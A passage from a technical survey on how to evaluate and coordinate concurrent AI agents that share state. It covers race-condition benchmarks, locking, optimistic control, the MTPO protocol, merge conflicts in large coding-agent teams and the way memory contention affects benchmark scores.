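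In this task, Opus 5 checked the policy again without being prompted and got all ten cases right. Claude Sonnet 5 got one of ten right. When the approval page showed the current policy, it got nine of ten right, but this gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The same version of Opus missed every silent change in the other task, so a model's result on one staged task is a poor guide to its result on another.

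Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, use even tighter timing. They built 40 tasks from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. For each task, they planted a false sentence in a file. As soon as the agent had read it, a program they call a race controller restored the true sentence. They then graded the answer against the true version. Without the planted sentence, all three models answered all 40 questions correctly. With it, Claude Sonnet 5 got 20 right, GLM 5.2 got 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 24.

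The models scored perfectly without the race, so difficult questions are unlikely to explain the failures. It is less clear why the models still got about half the answers right during the race. They may have reread the file or already known the fact, since HotpotQA draws on public information. The conditions were also harsh, because the file changed immediately after the agent read it and the agent had no particular reason to look again.

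A delay alone does not create this kind of race. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives one agent two or three unrelated tasks at once and delays the results of its tool calls. A good agent works on another task while it waits and returns when the result arrives. The best of 19 models, GPT-4.1, completed 38% of the 712 sets of tasks. Weaker models often continued a task before the result they needed had arrived, which is an ordering error within one run. Because no other agent writes to anything, *AsyncTool* can't test how a model handles lost updates or values that someone else has changed. It does test whether an agent can tell a request from a finished result, the distinction that the immediate scoring in the replay experiment missed.

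These scripts stage only one side of a conflict. The simulated party doesn't read what the agent writes or change its plans, and it has no work that the agent could ruin. In the canary case, a script could test B by changing the image after B read it, but it wouldn't show whether A would notice the canary.

### Forcing simultaneous choices

Another approach divides time into steps and has every agent choose before seeing what the others chose. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) does this with the dining philosophers problem, a classic computer science puzzle. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, they reach a deadlock, in which everyone is waiting for a neighbour's fork and nobody can eat.

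At each step, a model playing one philosopher can take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it holds or wait. If two philosophers reach for the same fork, the one with the lower number gets it. In simultaneous mode, all five models choose at the same time, based on the same state of the table. In sequential mode, they take turns, and each sees the result of the previous move. Comparing the two modes isolates the effect of acting simultaneously, because the models, forks and rules stay the same.

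| Agent | Deadlock, simultaneous | Deadlock, sequential |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random choices | 13.3% | 0% |

Random choices did better than all five models in simultaneous mode, although with only 20 to 30 episodes for each, the gap to GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. Identical agents that reason the same way tend to reach for the same side, unlike agents that choose at random. The models are now several generations old, but a more capable model could have the same problem, since five copies of it may still reason alike.

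The sequential results for Claude and Grok need a different explanation. Hasan and BusiReddyGari also count an episode as a deadlock if the philosophers haven't eaten enough by the thirtieth step, and Claude in particular chose to wait so often that it ran out of time. The other form of deadlock is the circular wait that the puzzle is famous for, but even that is milder than a deadlock in the usual sense, because a philosopher could put a fork down at the next step. The percentages therefore combine excessive caution with circular waits.

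Increasing the group from five to ten reduced Gemini's deadlocks from 90% to 10%. A rough calculation suggests why. A deadlock requires all the philosophers to hold the fork on the same side, so ten choices have to match instead of five. If each of the 30 steps carries the same independent risk of deadlock, a 90% risk per episode means about 7.4% per step. If the philosophers also choose independently, doubling their number squares the risk per step, to about 0.55%. That gives 15% per episode, which is not far from 10%. The calculation ignores timeouts, but it shows how a fault that needs everyone to take part can become rarer in a larger group.

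DPBench gives precise control over what each agent knows, but it removes most of what makes agents slow and untidy. Every agent takes exactly one step at a time, so none can fall minutes behind, and no agent can overwrite another's work. The results concern competition for a resource and provide little evidence about stale reads.

### Searching every possible order

Each of these tests runs through only some of the possible orders of events. A model checker can go through all of them, provided the system is small and abstract enough. Take the two agents from the stock example, each of which reads the record and then writes it. Their four actions can happen in six orders. Two of these let one agent finish before the other starts, and the other four lose an update. (This doesn't mean that two thirds of real runs would fail, since the six orders aren't equally likely.)

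The number of possible orders grows quickly as agents are added. Two agents with three actions each can interleave in 20 ways, three agents in 1,680 and four in 369,600. A model checker saves work by merging orders that lead to the same system state, so it reports the number of distinct states it reached.

Khan used this method on S-Bus, software that sits between agents and their shared data. S-Bus records which version of each item an agent has fetched and refuses a save if any of those items has since changed. With three agents, the checker explored 20,763,484 states, up to 28 steps deep, and found none that broke the safety rules. To run the search with four agents, Khan lowered the limits on versions and retries, and the checker covered 2,811,301 states. Khan also has a machine-checked proof of the main rules for any number of agents, but it relies on one basic assumption that remains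 unproved.

The model checker also searched 247,249 states of a version of S-Bus that runs on three machines, and confirmed a gap that Khan already knew about. If the leading machine fails within about 5 milliseconds of a read, the record of that read may disappear, and an outdated save can then get through. The model checker can reach this state as readily as any other, but ordinary testing could easily miss such a short window. In 30 live trials, Khan shut down the leading machine after a read, and S-Bus refused the outdated save every time. However, those trials didn't test the gap, because they left enough time for the record to reach the other machines.

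A search can also look for faults instead of trying to rule them out. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan used such a search to show that two agents are enough for stale generation, and to find examples of three other faults with at most two items and four operations. Such an example proves that the fault is possible under the model's rules. But the model assumes that an agent always writes the same thing when it has read the same things. Khan acknowledges that a real agent might have written the same text even if it had seen the newer value.

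The S-Bus results depend on what the software counts as a read. It missed 74% of reads, mostly references to text the agent had fetched in an earlier step. Keeping the record for the whole session raised coverage to 99.8% of the items that agents said they had used. However, agents overstated their use by about a third according to a model judge and by half according to a human annotator.

No one has proved that the S-Bus program does exactly what the model describes, either. Khan checked this with a stress test of 884,110 attempted saves, using up to 64 agents. Of these, 809,710 were part of a comparison between S-Bus and two ordinary databases set up to do the same job, and the rest used S-Bus alone. None of the three systems accepted a save based on an outdated version.

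That total overstates the size of the test, because in 336,960 of the attempts in the comparison, each agent wrote only to its own item and no conflicts arose. The other 472,750 attempts were on shared items, and 427,308 of them ran into a conflict. If those conflicts are treated as independent, zero errors means the true error rate is probably below about 7 in a million. The test could have detected errors, since 97.5% of saves were corrupt in a smaller experiment with four agents and the version check turned off.

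The stress test also leaves out the agents. In the comparison with the two databases, a complete S-Bus run of six steps took between 0.1 and 1.2 seconds, too little time for a language model to respond at each step. The test is good evidence that the storage refuses outdated saves, but it can't show what a model does after a refusal.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it holds fixed | What it can show | What it misses |
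|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Tool calls, delays and order | Whether a policy for scoring or sharing changes the result | How a model would respond |
| Live agents with overlapping tasks | Tasks and starting state | Whether real agents damage each other's work | Orders that happen not to occur |
| Simulated changes | The other party's actions, and sometimes their timing | Whether an agent notices and handles a change | How another agent would react |
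| Simultaneous choices | Steps, rules and what each agent can see | The effect of choosing without seeing others' choices | Differences in speed, and stale reads over long periods |
| Exhaustive search | An abstract system of limited size | Whether any order within the limits breaks a rule | Errors in the real program, and how models behave |

None of these methods measures how often races happen in ordinary work, because somebody sets up the conflict on purpose in each one. But the methods can be combined. A search could find an order of events that leaves the canary on a bad image. A harness could then force that order with live agents, by holding back A's repair until B had created the canary, and repeat it enough times to see how often A notices. I would trust that result more than one from ten trials with uncontrolled timing, because every forced trial would contain the race.

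### What to vary and report

Experiments should test at least two or three group sizes, because adding agents can make problems more or less common. In DPBench, deadlocks became rarer when the number of agents doubled. In one of Khan's tests on a shared item, the proportion of saves that conflicted rose from 68% with 4 agents to 87% with 16, stayed there with 32 and fell to 75% with 64. It apparently fell because the agents had begun to queue for the storage.

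Overlap describes which items more than one run touches and whether each run reads or writes them. It can matter more than the number of agents. Khan had four live agents plan a data pipeline, each writing one part and reading all four. With the version check off, 590 of 639 saves relied on at least one outdated part. No two agents wrote to the same part, so counting only shared writes would have shown no overlap. A control with an irrelevant change, like the unrelated clinic session in EnvOS, helps separate the effect of overlap from the effect of extra activity.

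A delay is meaningful only relative to the interval it has to fall into. In the replay experiment, 25 milliseconds was enough because B set its value almost immediately. In a test with live agents, the same delay would usually end before the model had produced its next tool call. Evaluators should therefore report how long the agent took from reading to acting, as well as how late the other change came. They should also include zero delay and report the measured times, which can differ from the intended ones. Casheekar and Tangirala's intended delay of 25 milliseconds had a measured median of 29.8 milliseconds.

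A test should run each pair in both orders and record what triggers each change, whether a clock, a request or the agent's own read. With live agents, the evaluator can't always choose the order, but the harness can log when each action started and when it took effect. It should record both times because a write that A requested before B began may still take effect after B has begun.

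## How well do locks, retries and notifications work when agents must share state?

Locks and retries can keep agents from damaging one another's work, but in their textbook forms they lose most of the time saved by running agents concurrently. An experiment compared these methods with notifying an agent of a change and letting it repair its own work, and notification did better on pairs of tasks chosen to conflict. Engineers who run large teams of coding agents mostly use simpler measures, such as dividing up the work and giving agents separate copies of the code.

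### Locks

Under two-phase locking, an agent takes a lock on each item before using it and keeps all its locks until it finishes. A shared lock, for reading, lets other agents read the item too, while an exclusive lock, for writing, blocks all other agents from using it.

In the shop with 10 units in stock, agent A has an order for 3 and agent B has an order for 4. If A locks the record exclusively before reading it, B has to wait. A writes 7, B then reads 7 and writes 3, and neither update is lost. If both agents instead begin with shared locks, because they are only reading, each needs the other to release its lock before it can write, and they deadlock. The software then has to choose one agent, undo its work and make it start again.

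A database transaction holds its locks for milliseconds, but an agent that thinks for three minutes between reading and writing holds its locks the whole time. Agents also read widely, so they lock many items they will never change. Lyu and colleagues found that this made deadlocks routine, because both agents took shared locks on much of the system at the start and then blocked each other's writes.

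Changing how much a lock covers doesn't solve the problem. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Atomix* that a lock on a single tool call leaves the gap between reading and writing unprotected, while a lock on a whole workflow makes agents with unrelated work wait for each other. Irreversible actions also make deadlocks hard to resolve, because breaking a deadlock requires undoing one agent's work, which is impossible if that agent has already emailed a customer.

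Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used a lock to coordinate a team of coding agents of equal status. Its engineer Wilson Lin described the setup in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026). The agents claimed tasks in a shared file, and the lock was meant to stop two of them from taking the same task. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three. Some held the lock too long or never released it, and others changed the file without taking it. A harness that manages the locks itself would prevent those mistakes, but Lin reports that the lock was a bottleneck even when agents used it correctly.

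Locks on tasks worked better for Nicholas Carlini, who describes them in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Anthropic, February 2026). Sixteen agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, and each claimed a task by adding a text file to the shared code repository. If another agent had already claimed the task, the version-control software, git, rejected the claim and the agent picked a different task. An agent could therefore keep its claim for hours without making anyone wait. However, the locks only prevented duplicated work, and two agents with different tasks could still edit the same code.

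### Checking at commit

Under optimistic control, agents take no locks. Each agent keeps its changes in a private buffer until it is ready to commit them (make them final). The software then checks whether the data the agent read has changed since. If it hasn't, the software installs the agent's changes. Otherwise, it discards them and the agent starts again.

In the shop, A and B both read version 1 of the record, which shows 10 units. A commits a new count of 7, and the record moves to version 2. The software rejects B's count of 6 because B calculated it from version 1, so B reads the new count of 7, subtracts its 4 units and commits 3.

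The drawback is that a refusal wastes the agent's work. By the earlier formula, an attempt of length T avoids a conflict with probability exp(−rT), so an agent that restarts after every conflict needs exp(rT) attempts on average. If one other agent makes a conflicting write every ten minutes, a ten-minute task needs about 2.7 attempts. With nine such agents, the formula gives about 8,100. The real figure would be much lower, because agents that keep restarting commit fewer writes, but this method clearly works badly for long tasks on data that other agents change often.

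Optimistic control also assumes that the software can hold changes back. Lyu and colleagues point out that an agent repairing a live cluster has to apply a change to see whether it helped, so holding the change in a private buffer doesn't help. An email can be held in a buffer, but the agent can't receive a reply until it is sent.

Mohammadi and colleagues' software, Atomix, treats actions differently depending on whether they can be undone. Suppose an agent books a hotel and a flight and then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the bookings at once and cancels them if a later step fails, but holds the email until the whole transaction commits. In a test of 1,000 emails, it sent all 500 valid ones and none of the 500 invalid ones. The approach depends on someone classifying each action correctly. Other people can also see a booking before Atomix cancels it, and cancelling may incur a fee.

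### What should the check compare?

Many refusals are unnecessary, because a record can change without making the planned action wrong. In the shop, B could submit the instruction "subtract 4 if at least 4 units remain". When A's order reduces the stock to 7, the version changes but B's condition still holds, so the order can go through without B reconsidering it.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared such checks on a PostgreSQL database. The tests used sixteen operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone a role, and a script changed something just before each write. Half of these changes made the write unsafe and the rest were harmless. All three checks in the table stopped every unsafe write that the conditions covered, but they differed widely in how they handled harmless changes.

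| What has to hold for the write to proceed | Harmless changes that blocked it |
|---|---|
| Nothing in the system has changed | 100% |
| The record still has the same version | 80% |
| The conditions that make the write safe are still true | 0% |

The 80% figure depends on the researchers' mix of cases. A version check blocks every change to the record, and 80% of the harmless changes in the test were changes to the record. The rate in real use could be far higher or lower.

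A condition check catches only the dangers that its conditions cover. Zheng and colleagues tried five dangers that their conditions didn't mention, and all five writes went through. The version check stopped three of them but missed the two in which the relevant change was in another table. In one of the missed cases, an agent deletes a file that another job has just started to use.

The researchers then tried to repair that case by adding "no other job refers to this file" to the conditions. This caught references that were already in the database, but in all 100 trials it missed one that another program was adding at the same moment. A brief lock that both programs had to take before checking fixed the problem and added about 0.2 milliseconds to a deletion. Locks are therefore still practical for agents if the harness takes them after the model has finished generating, checks the conditions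 again, writes, and then releases the locks.

The harness should also record which version the agent read. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the version number in the model's request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. The small model Phi-4-mini gave a different version number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its requests. The wrong number sometimes matched the current version, so the outdated write passed the check. When the same check used the harness's record instead, it let no unsafe writes through.

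A refusal also has to include enough information for the agent to act on. Zheng and colleagues blocked 1,839 actions that were no longer safe and varied the refusal message.

| What the agent learned after the refusal | Tried the unsafe action again |
|---|---|
| The version had changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the data | 48.2% |
| The version had changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
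| A condition had failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
| Which condition had failed, with its current value | 1.6% |

The check would have stopped these attempts too, so they mainly waste time. The models were small open models that run on a single machine. Stronger models may depend less on the wording.

Cursor also tried optimistic concurrency control, which Lin found simpler and more robust than locks. But the agents kept to small, safe changes and avoided hard problems. Lin blames the lack of hierarchy among them. The version with locks had no hierarchy either, so the agents' caution is weak evidence against optimistic control itself.

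### Dividing the work

If no two agents write to the same record, they can't overwrite each other. The shop could split its 10 units into two records of 5, one for each agent. A takes 3 from its record and B takes 4 from the other, leaving 2 and 1. Neither has to wait or retry, however long it takes. But with the stock split this way, an order for 6 would fail even when all 10 units are available.

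Irreversible actions remain a problem because the agents' reads are still unprotected, as in the canary case. B can add up both records and email a customer a total that is wrong by the time it arrives. Somebody also has to know in advance what each agent will write, which Lyu and colleagues consider often impossible when agents plan as they work.

Cursor nevertheless settled on this approach. Planner agents break up the project, and worker agents each complete one piece without talking to other workers. In an interview with the programmer Simon Willison, Lin said that most commits (saved sets of changes) caused no merge conflicts, because the planners gave the workers tasks with little overlap.

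Some work is hard to divide among agents. Carlini's agents could easily split up hundreds of failing tests, but compiling the Linux kernel was one large task, so they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by changing the test harness to compile most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the agents' new compiler. Different agents then ran into different bugs and could work on them at the same time.

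### Separate copies

Engineers can also give each agent a copy of everything and merge the copies afterwards, instead of dividing the work in advance. In the shop, A's copy ends at 7 units and B's at 6. A program that merges text would find two replacements for the same line and couldn't calculate the correct total from them. A rule that adds up the changes would give the correct total, 10 − 3 − 4 = 3. But if each agent had an order for 6, the same rule would leave −2 units.

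When each agent works on its own copy of the shared state, no agent has to wait during another's long inference, but the copies drift apart and agents discover conflicts only after they have done the work. An agent can safely delete files in its own copy, but an email it sends reaches a real customer even if the merge later discards the work behind it.

Merge conflicts are common enough to matter. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found that 79.4% of AI agents' pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project) overlapped in time with others. When the researchers repeated the merges for 747 pairs, text conflicts arose in 19.8% of pairs from the same kind of agent and 41.7% of pairs from different kinds. These figures leave out changes that merge cleanly but don't work together, so they probably understate the problem.

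Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, tested whether giving agents separate working copies improves the finished work. In their system, CAID, a manager agent works out which parts of a project depend on others and assigns pieces to "engineer" agents. Each engineer works in its own copy, called a git worktree, and tests its changes before the manager merges them. An engineer whose changes cause a conflict fetches the latest version and resolves it.

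For comparison, all the engineers worked in one shared copy, and the manager told them to stay out of each other's files. Every agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5. PaperBench asks agents to reproduce the main contributions of a research paper, and Commit0-Lite asks them to write Python libraries that pass a set of tests.

| Arrangement | PaperBench score | Commit0-Lite score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 57.2% | 53.1% |
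| Team sharing one copy | 55.5% | 56.1% |
| Team with separate copies | 63.3% | 59.1% |

Separate copies helped on both benchmarks, by 7.8 and 3.0 points. Sharing one copy made the team worse than a single agent only on PaperBench, where the manager had to work out the project's structure from the paper. In Commit0-Lite the files and tests already show how the parts fit together, so agents may find it easier to follow instructions to keep apart.

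The smaller gain could partly be chance, because results depend heavily on how the manager divides the work. In two runs on one library, CAID passed 8.7% and 34.3% of the tests. Geng and Neubig attribute the difference to one important file, which the manager assigned to an engineer only in the better run.

The gains were also expensive. On PaperBench, the team with separate copies cost about twice as much as one agent and took 15% longer. On Commit0-Lite, it cost more than four times as much and took more than twice as long. The engineers worked in parallel, but merging and testing happened one change at a time. Commit0-Lite scores rose when the team grew from two engineers to four, but fell with eight.

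### Merging in very large teams

A step that every change has to pass through can become a bottleneck. *Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin, February 2026) describes how Cursor added an "integrator" agent to control quality and merge the work of hundreds of others. It couldn't keep up, so the engineers removed it. They also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors, because one typo could halt the whole team while many agents tried to fix it at once. The system then reached about 1,000 commits an hour. Lin accepts a small, steady rate of errors, with a final pass to clean up the code before release.

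Lin wrote in January that workers could handle conflicts themselves, but by July had come to the opposite view in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. Workers facing a conflict tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own, so Cursor now gives the conflict to a separate, neutral agent. Carlini, by contrast, reports that merge conflicts were frequent but Claude resolved them without trouble. Carlini used 16 agents, compared with hundreds at Cursor, and Cursor often uses cheaper models as workers.

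Lin tested the old and new systems by having each rebuild the database program SQLite from its manual. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts in less than two hours, before the engineers paused it. The new one produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours. In the old run, 1,173 agents touched the most contested file, which had 7,771 conflicts. The most contested file in the new run had 47 conflicts.

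It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the merging agent. Cursor had also built its own version-control software, started breaking up oversized files, and told planners not to let two groups make the same design decision. The old run's tens of thousands of conflicts also seem inconsistent with Lin's earlier remark that most commits had no conflicts. That remark was about a different project, a web browser, so the success of dividing up the work may depend heavily on the project and the model.

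Separate copies can also take up too much disk space. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes using 64 Claude agents to convert Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to Rust in 11 days. At first the agents shared one working copy. Within about two minutes, one had run `git stash`, which sets aside everybody's uncommitted changes, and another had run a command that discards them. Sumner didn't have enough disk space for 64 copies, so 16 agents shared each of four copies. Sumner also banned these commands and allowed agents to commit only specific files.

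These reports come from companies that sell coding agents or the models behind them, and none compares locks with other methods in a controlled experiment. They are most useful as evidence of what goes wrong at a scale academic experiments don't reach.

### How notifications work in MTPO

Lyu and colleagues' protocol, Monotonic Trajectory Pre-Order (MTPO), replaces waiting and restarting with repair. It works as follows:

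1. When the agents start, the software gives each a fixed place in an order. The final result has to match what they would have produced by working one after another in that order.
2. When an agent reads something, it sees changes by agents before it in the order but not by those after it.
3. Writes take effect at once. If an earlier agent's write arrives late, the software puts it in its proper place, undoing and reapplying later agents' writes where necessary.
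4. If an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has already read, the software notifies the later agent.
5. The notified agent decides whether the change affects its plan and redoes only the steps that relied on the old value.

Suppose A comes before B in the order, but B happens to act first in the shop.

| Step | Action | Stock record | How the software responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B reads the record | 10 | It returns 10 |
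| 2 | B writes 6 | 6 | It applies the write at once |
| 3 | A reads the record | 6 | It returns 10, hiding B's later write |
| 4 | A writes 7 | 6 | It files A's write before B's and notifies B that the stock was 7 |
| 5 | B subtracts 4 from 7 and writes 3 | 3 | It applies the correction |

At step 4 the record stays at 6, because B's write would have replaced A's anyway. If the agents had used "subtract 3" and "subtract 4" instead, the software could have corrected the order without B's help. It would have added B's 4 units back, applied A's subtraction and then repeated B's, leaving 3.

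To make this possible, each tool that changes something comes with an inverse operation. Before the tool runs, the software saves whatever the inverse needs, such as a copy of a database that the agent is about to delete. Some actions have no inverse, such as sending an email or making a payment. The software holds these until every earlier agent has committed, so the last of many agents might wait a long time to send one message.

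The fixed order prevents agents from correcting each other forever. Suppose A has to set x to half of y, B has to set y to half of x, and both values start at 8. If every change notifies the other agent, each correction makes the other agent's value outdated, and the numbers keep shrinking. If A comes first in the order, A sets x to 4, B sets y to 2, and the process stops because B's change doesn't notify A.

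Lyu and colleagues prove that the result is serializable if two assumptions hold. First, agents must act only through tools that correctly declare what they read and change, and must deal with each notification before doing anything else. Second, agents must correctly judge which of their steps a change affects, and repair exactly those. As with any serial-order guarantee, each agent must also be able to do its task alone. Software can enforce much of the first assumption, but the second depends on the model's judgement, so only experiments can show how often it holds.

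Somebody also has to write the tools. On a Kubernetes system that offered only a command line, Lyu and colleagues had a separate agent build them during a series of 71 repair tasks. The agent built 25 tools, 12 of which made changes, and found a working inverse for each of those 12. It had built half of the tools after 13 tasks, so the effort fell over time.

### The ten-workload experiment

Lyu and colleagues compared MTPO with the older methods on their ten pairs of conflicting tasks. They ran each pair ten times under every method, using the inexpensive model DeepSeek v4 Flash for both agents. A trial counted as correct if its final state met the serial-order conditions, and it failed if either agent had to restart five times.

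| Method | Correct trials | Speed compared with serial | Token cost compared with serial | Interruptions per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 13% | about 1.5× | about the same | none |
| Two-phase locking | well above 13% | 1.04× | substantially higher | 0.81 deadlocks |
| Optimistic control | well above 13% | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 restarts |
| MTPO | within 5% of serial | 1.4× | 1.15× | none |

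Running two agents at once without coordination took about two thirds as long as running them one after the other, because each pair took only as long as its slower task. MTPO kept most of that saving. Locking was only 4% faster than running the agents one after the other, and optimistic control was slower.

In the canary case under MTPO, agent B corrected the canary's image with a single command, 6.4 seconds after agent A's repair. Under optimistic control, agent B had to redo its whole task, which took about 29 seconds.

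In five of the 100 MTPO trials, an agent received a notification but wrongly decided that it didn't matter. With so few trials, the true rate for these tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better, which seems likely, but they tested only one model on these pairs.

Conflicts are probably rarer in ordinary work than in these hand-picked pairs, so locks would block agents less often, optimistic control would force fewer restarts, and MTPO would have less of an advantage. Each trial also had only two agents. In a larger team, one late write could lead to many notifications and repairs, and the experiment doesn't show how much extra work that would create.

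The comparison also used fairly crude versions of the older methods. Optimistic control restarted an agent after any conflict over something it had read, even if the conflict was harmless. The condition checks that Zheng and colleagues tested would have avoided some of those restarts, and a brief lock just before the write would have avoided some of the deadlocks. A fairer test would compare MTPO with these improved versions.

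### Which methods suit a test of sharing?

In an evaluation of how agents share a system, the coordination method determines what the score measures. If the harness makes agents take turns, the test is no longer concurrent, and if it gives them separate copies and scores each copy alone, they no longer share anything. Evaluators therefore have to choose a method that suits what they want to measure.

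| Question | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|
| Do agents notice and handle conflicts unaided? | One shared copy with no protection, and a log of every read and write |
| Do they recover after a refusal? | A check at each write, with the same wording for every agent |
| Can they judge whether a change matters? | Notifications, some of them about irrelevant changes |
| Can they divide up a job? | A common goal, with no parts assigned in advance |
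| Can they combine their work? | Separate copies, scored after the merge |

Yang and colleagues recommend testing without any concurrency control, because this reveals which failures current models produce by themselves. That is a sensible starting point, but it can't show how agents would perform in a system that already rejects outdated writes. An evaluator who wants to predict performance in a particular product should test with that product's concurrency control.

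Two-phase locking suits tests of how agents behave while waiting, but it is a poor default because waiting for locks can push an agent past its time limit. The agent's score would then partly measure how long the other agent took to think. MTPO notifies agents of changes, which is a drawback when testing whether they notice changes on their own.

Evaluators should also include a serial baseline, whatever method they use. Yang and colleagues suggest varying the amount of contention and measuring how often conflicts occur, how many the agents resolve, how much computation is wasted on restarts and how much work actually happens in parallel. Irreversible actions can go to a simulated service, such as a mailbox that records messages without delivering them. The agent shouldn't be able to recall a message, but the harness must be able to clear the mailbox before the next trial.

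Evaluators should publish the coordination method and the model with each score, because the same model can score quite differently under another method, as it did in the CAID experiment.

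## How does competition for computing resources change an agent's score?

Competition for computing resources mostly lowers scores, by crashing runs or slowing them past their time limits. Runs with separate files and databases can still compete, because they may share a machine, a model provider account, or the server that runs the model. Other users' requests to that server can also change what a model writes, though this probably makes scores noisier rather than lower.

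### What runs compete for

Harnesses usually put each run in a container, which keeps the run's files and programs separate from those of other runs on the same machine. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much memory Claude Code used inside containers on 144 programming tasks. Memory use was about 185 MB at rest and jumped to between 500 MB and 2 GB for a second or two when the agent ran tests or installed software. In the most extreme case, it peaked at 4,060 MB but averaged 264 MB.

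Memory also ran short well before processor time did. A machine with 128 GB of memory can reserve 2 to 4 GB each for 32 to 64 agents, which would use less than 36% of the test machine's 24 processor cores. Operators are therefore tempted to run more agents and hope that their memory peaks don't coincide. Zheng, Yang and colleagues replayed the memory use of three runs at once in 1,100 MB of memory, with peaks that added up to about 1,233 MB. Any one of the runs would have fitted easily, but together they ran out of memory and the operating system killed one. When the researchers made the two less important runs wait for memory, all three finished.

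A shortage of processor time or disk speed slows runs instead of killing them. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) reports that 256 environments on one machine ran more slowly because they competed for both. Agents that share a container can also compete for less obvious resources. *AOS-Bench* (2026) searched 390 such trials for signs of conflict and found text suggesting a full disk in 56, too many processes or open files in 47, competition for file locks in 29 and clashes over network ports in 12. Nobody has confirmed these matches individually, so the counts don't show how often these conflicts occurred.

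Runs on different machines can still share a request quota, the number of calls a provider allows an account in a given period. Epoch AI, a research group, compared companies that host the same open models by testing each on a set of science questions. It retried failed requests up to three times and scored any remaining errors as wrong answers, which is not its usual policy. Some providers refused enough requests to lower their scores substantially.

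Refused requests affect agents more than models answering single questions, because an agent's task takes many calls. If each call has a 1% chance of failing permanently and a task needs 50 calls, about 39% of runs will have at least one failure. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, ran only four agents at a time, partly to avoid rate limits.

### A container's guarantee and its limit

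Container software has two memory settings. The guaranteed allocation is the amount it reserves for the container, and the hard limit is the amount at which it kills the container. A container can use memory above its guaranteed allocation, up to the hard limit, only if the machine has some to spare.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Gian Segato, 2026) describes how these settings affected scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, another benchmark of command-line tasks. The benchmark recommends how much memory and processor power each task should have. Anthropic's engineers had used the recommended amount as both the guarantee and the limit, so even a momentary spike in use could kill a container. As many as 6% of tasks failed with infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The scores also didn't match the public leaderboard, whose maintainers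 used a service that let containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

### Six resource settings

Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from the strict one to no cap, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The table shows three of them.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
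| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | No significant difference (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Increasing computing resources up to about three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. The infrastructure error rate fell by 3.7 points, but the success rate barely changed because most of the runs that had been crashing would have failed anyway.

From there to no cap, errors fell by only 1.6 points and success rose by almost 4. Even if every run saved from crashing had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the gain. The rest apparently came from agents using approaches that only work with plenty of memory. For example, one task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model, and some AI models begin by installing a large set of Python packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation,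 before the agent has written any of the solution. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

The limit therefore affects which skills raise an agent's score, as well as how many runs crash. The change at three times the recommended amount is specific to these tasks, and six settings are too few to locate it exactly.

Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, in which agents fix reported faults in real software. It tested 227 problems with 10 samples each, varying the memory up to five times the baseline. Scores rose with each increase in memory, and were 1.54 points above the baseline score at the highest level. That difference is about 35 runs out of 2,270, which could be due to chance. A smaller effect is plausible because these tasks need less memory.

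Neither experiment varied the number of neighbouring runs. They show what happens when a container can use less memory, and a crowded machine is only one possible reason for that. A fixed limit also applies throughout a run, whereas a neighbour's spike may last two seconds. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day and suspects that the model's servers respond more slowly when busy, but it has not measured this.

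### Sixteen containers on one machine

Suppose a machine with 64 GB of memory hosts 16 containers, each guaranteed 4 GB and allowed 12 GB. The guarantees add up to exactly 64 GB. If two containers rise to 12 GB while the other 14 use 4 GB each, total demand is

2 × 12 + 14 × 4 = 80 GB

The machine is 16 GB short, so the operating system may have to kill a process, even though no container has exceeded its limit. If the other 14 containers had been using 1 GB each, demand would have been 38 GB and both spikes would have been harmless.

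The table gives illustrative figures for how often this would happen. It assumes that each container spends 2% of its time at 12 GB, independently of the others. Zheng, Yang and colleagues found that agents were at peak demand less than 2% of the time.

| Memory used by each container not at its peak | Peaks the machine can absorb at once | Chance of a shortage at a given moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 4 | 0.001% |
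| 2 GB | 3 | 0.02% |
| 3 GB | 1 | 4% |
| 4 GB | 0 | 28% |

The risk depends much more on what neighbouring runs use between peaks than on the peaks. Assuming that runs are independent is also optimistic for evaluations, because ten attempts at one task, started together, may all install the same large package at about the same time. Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026) created this situation in *TenonAgent* by launching identical recorded runs together, and many ran out of memory when there was no memory control.

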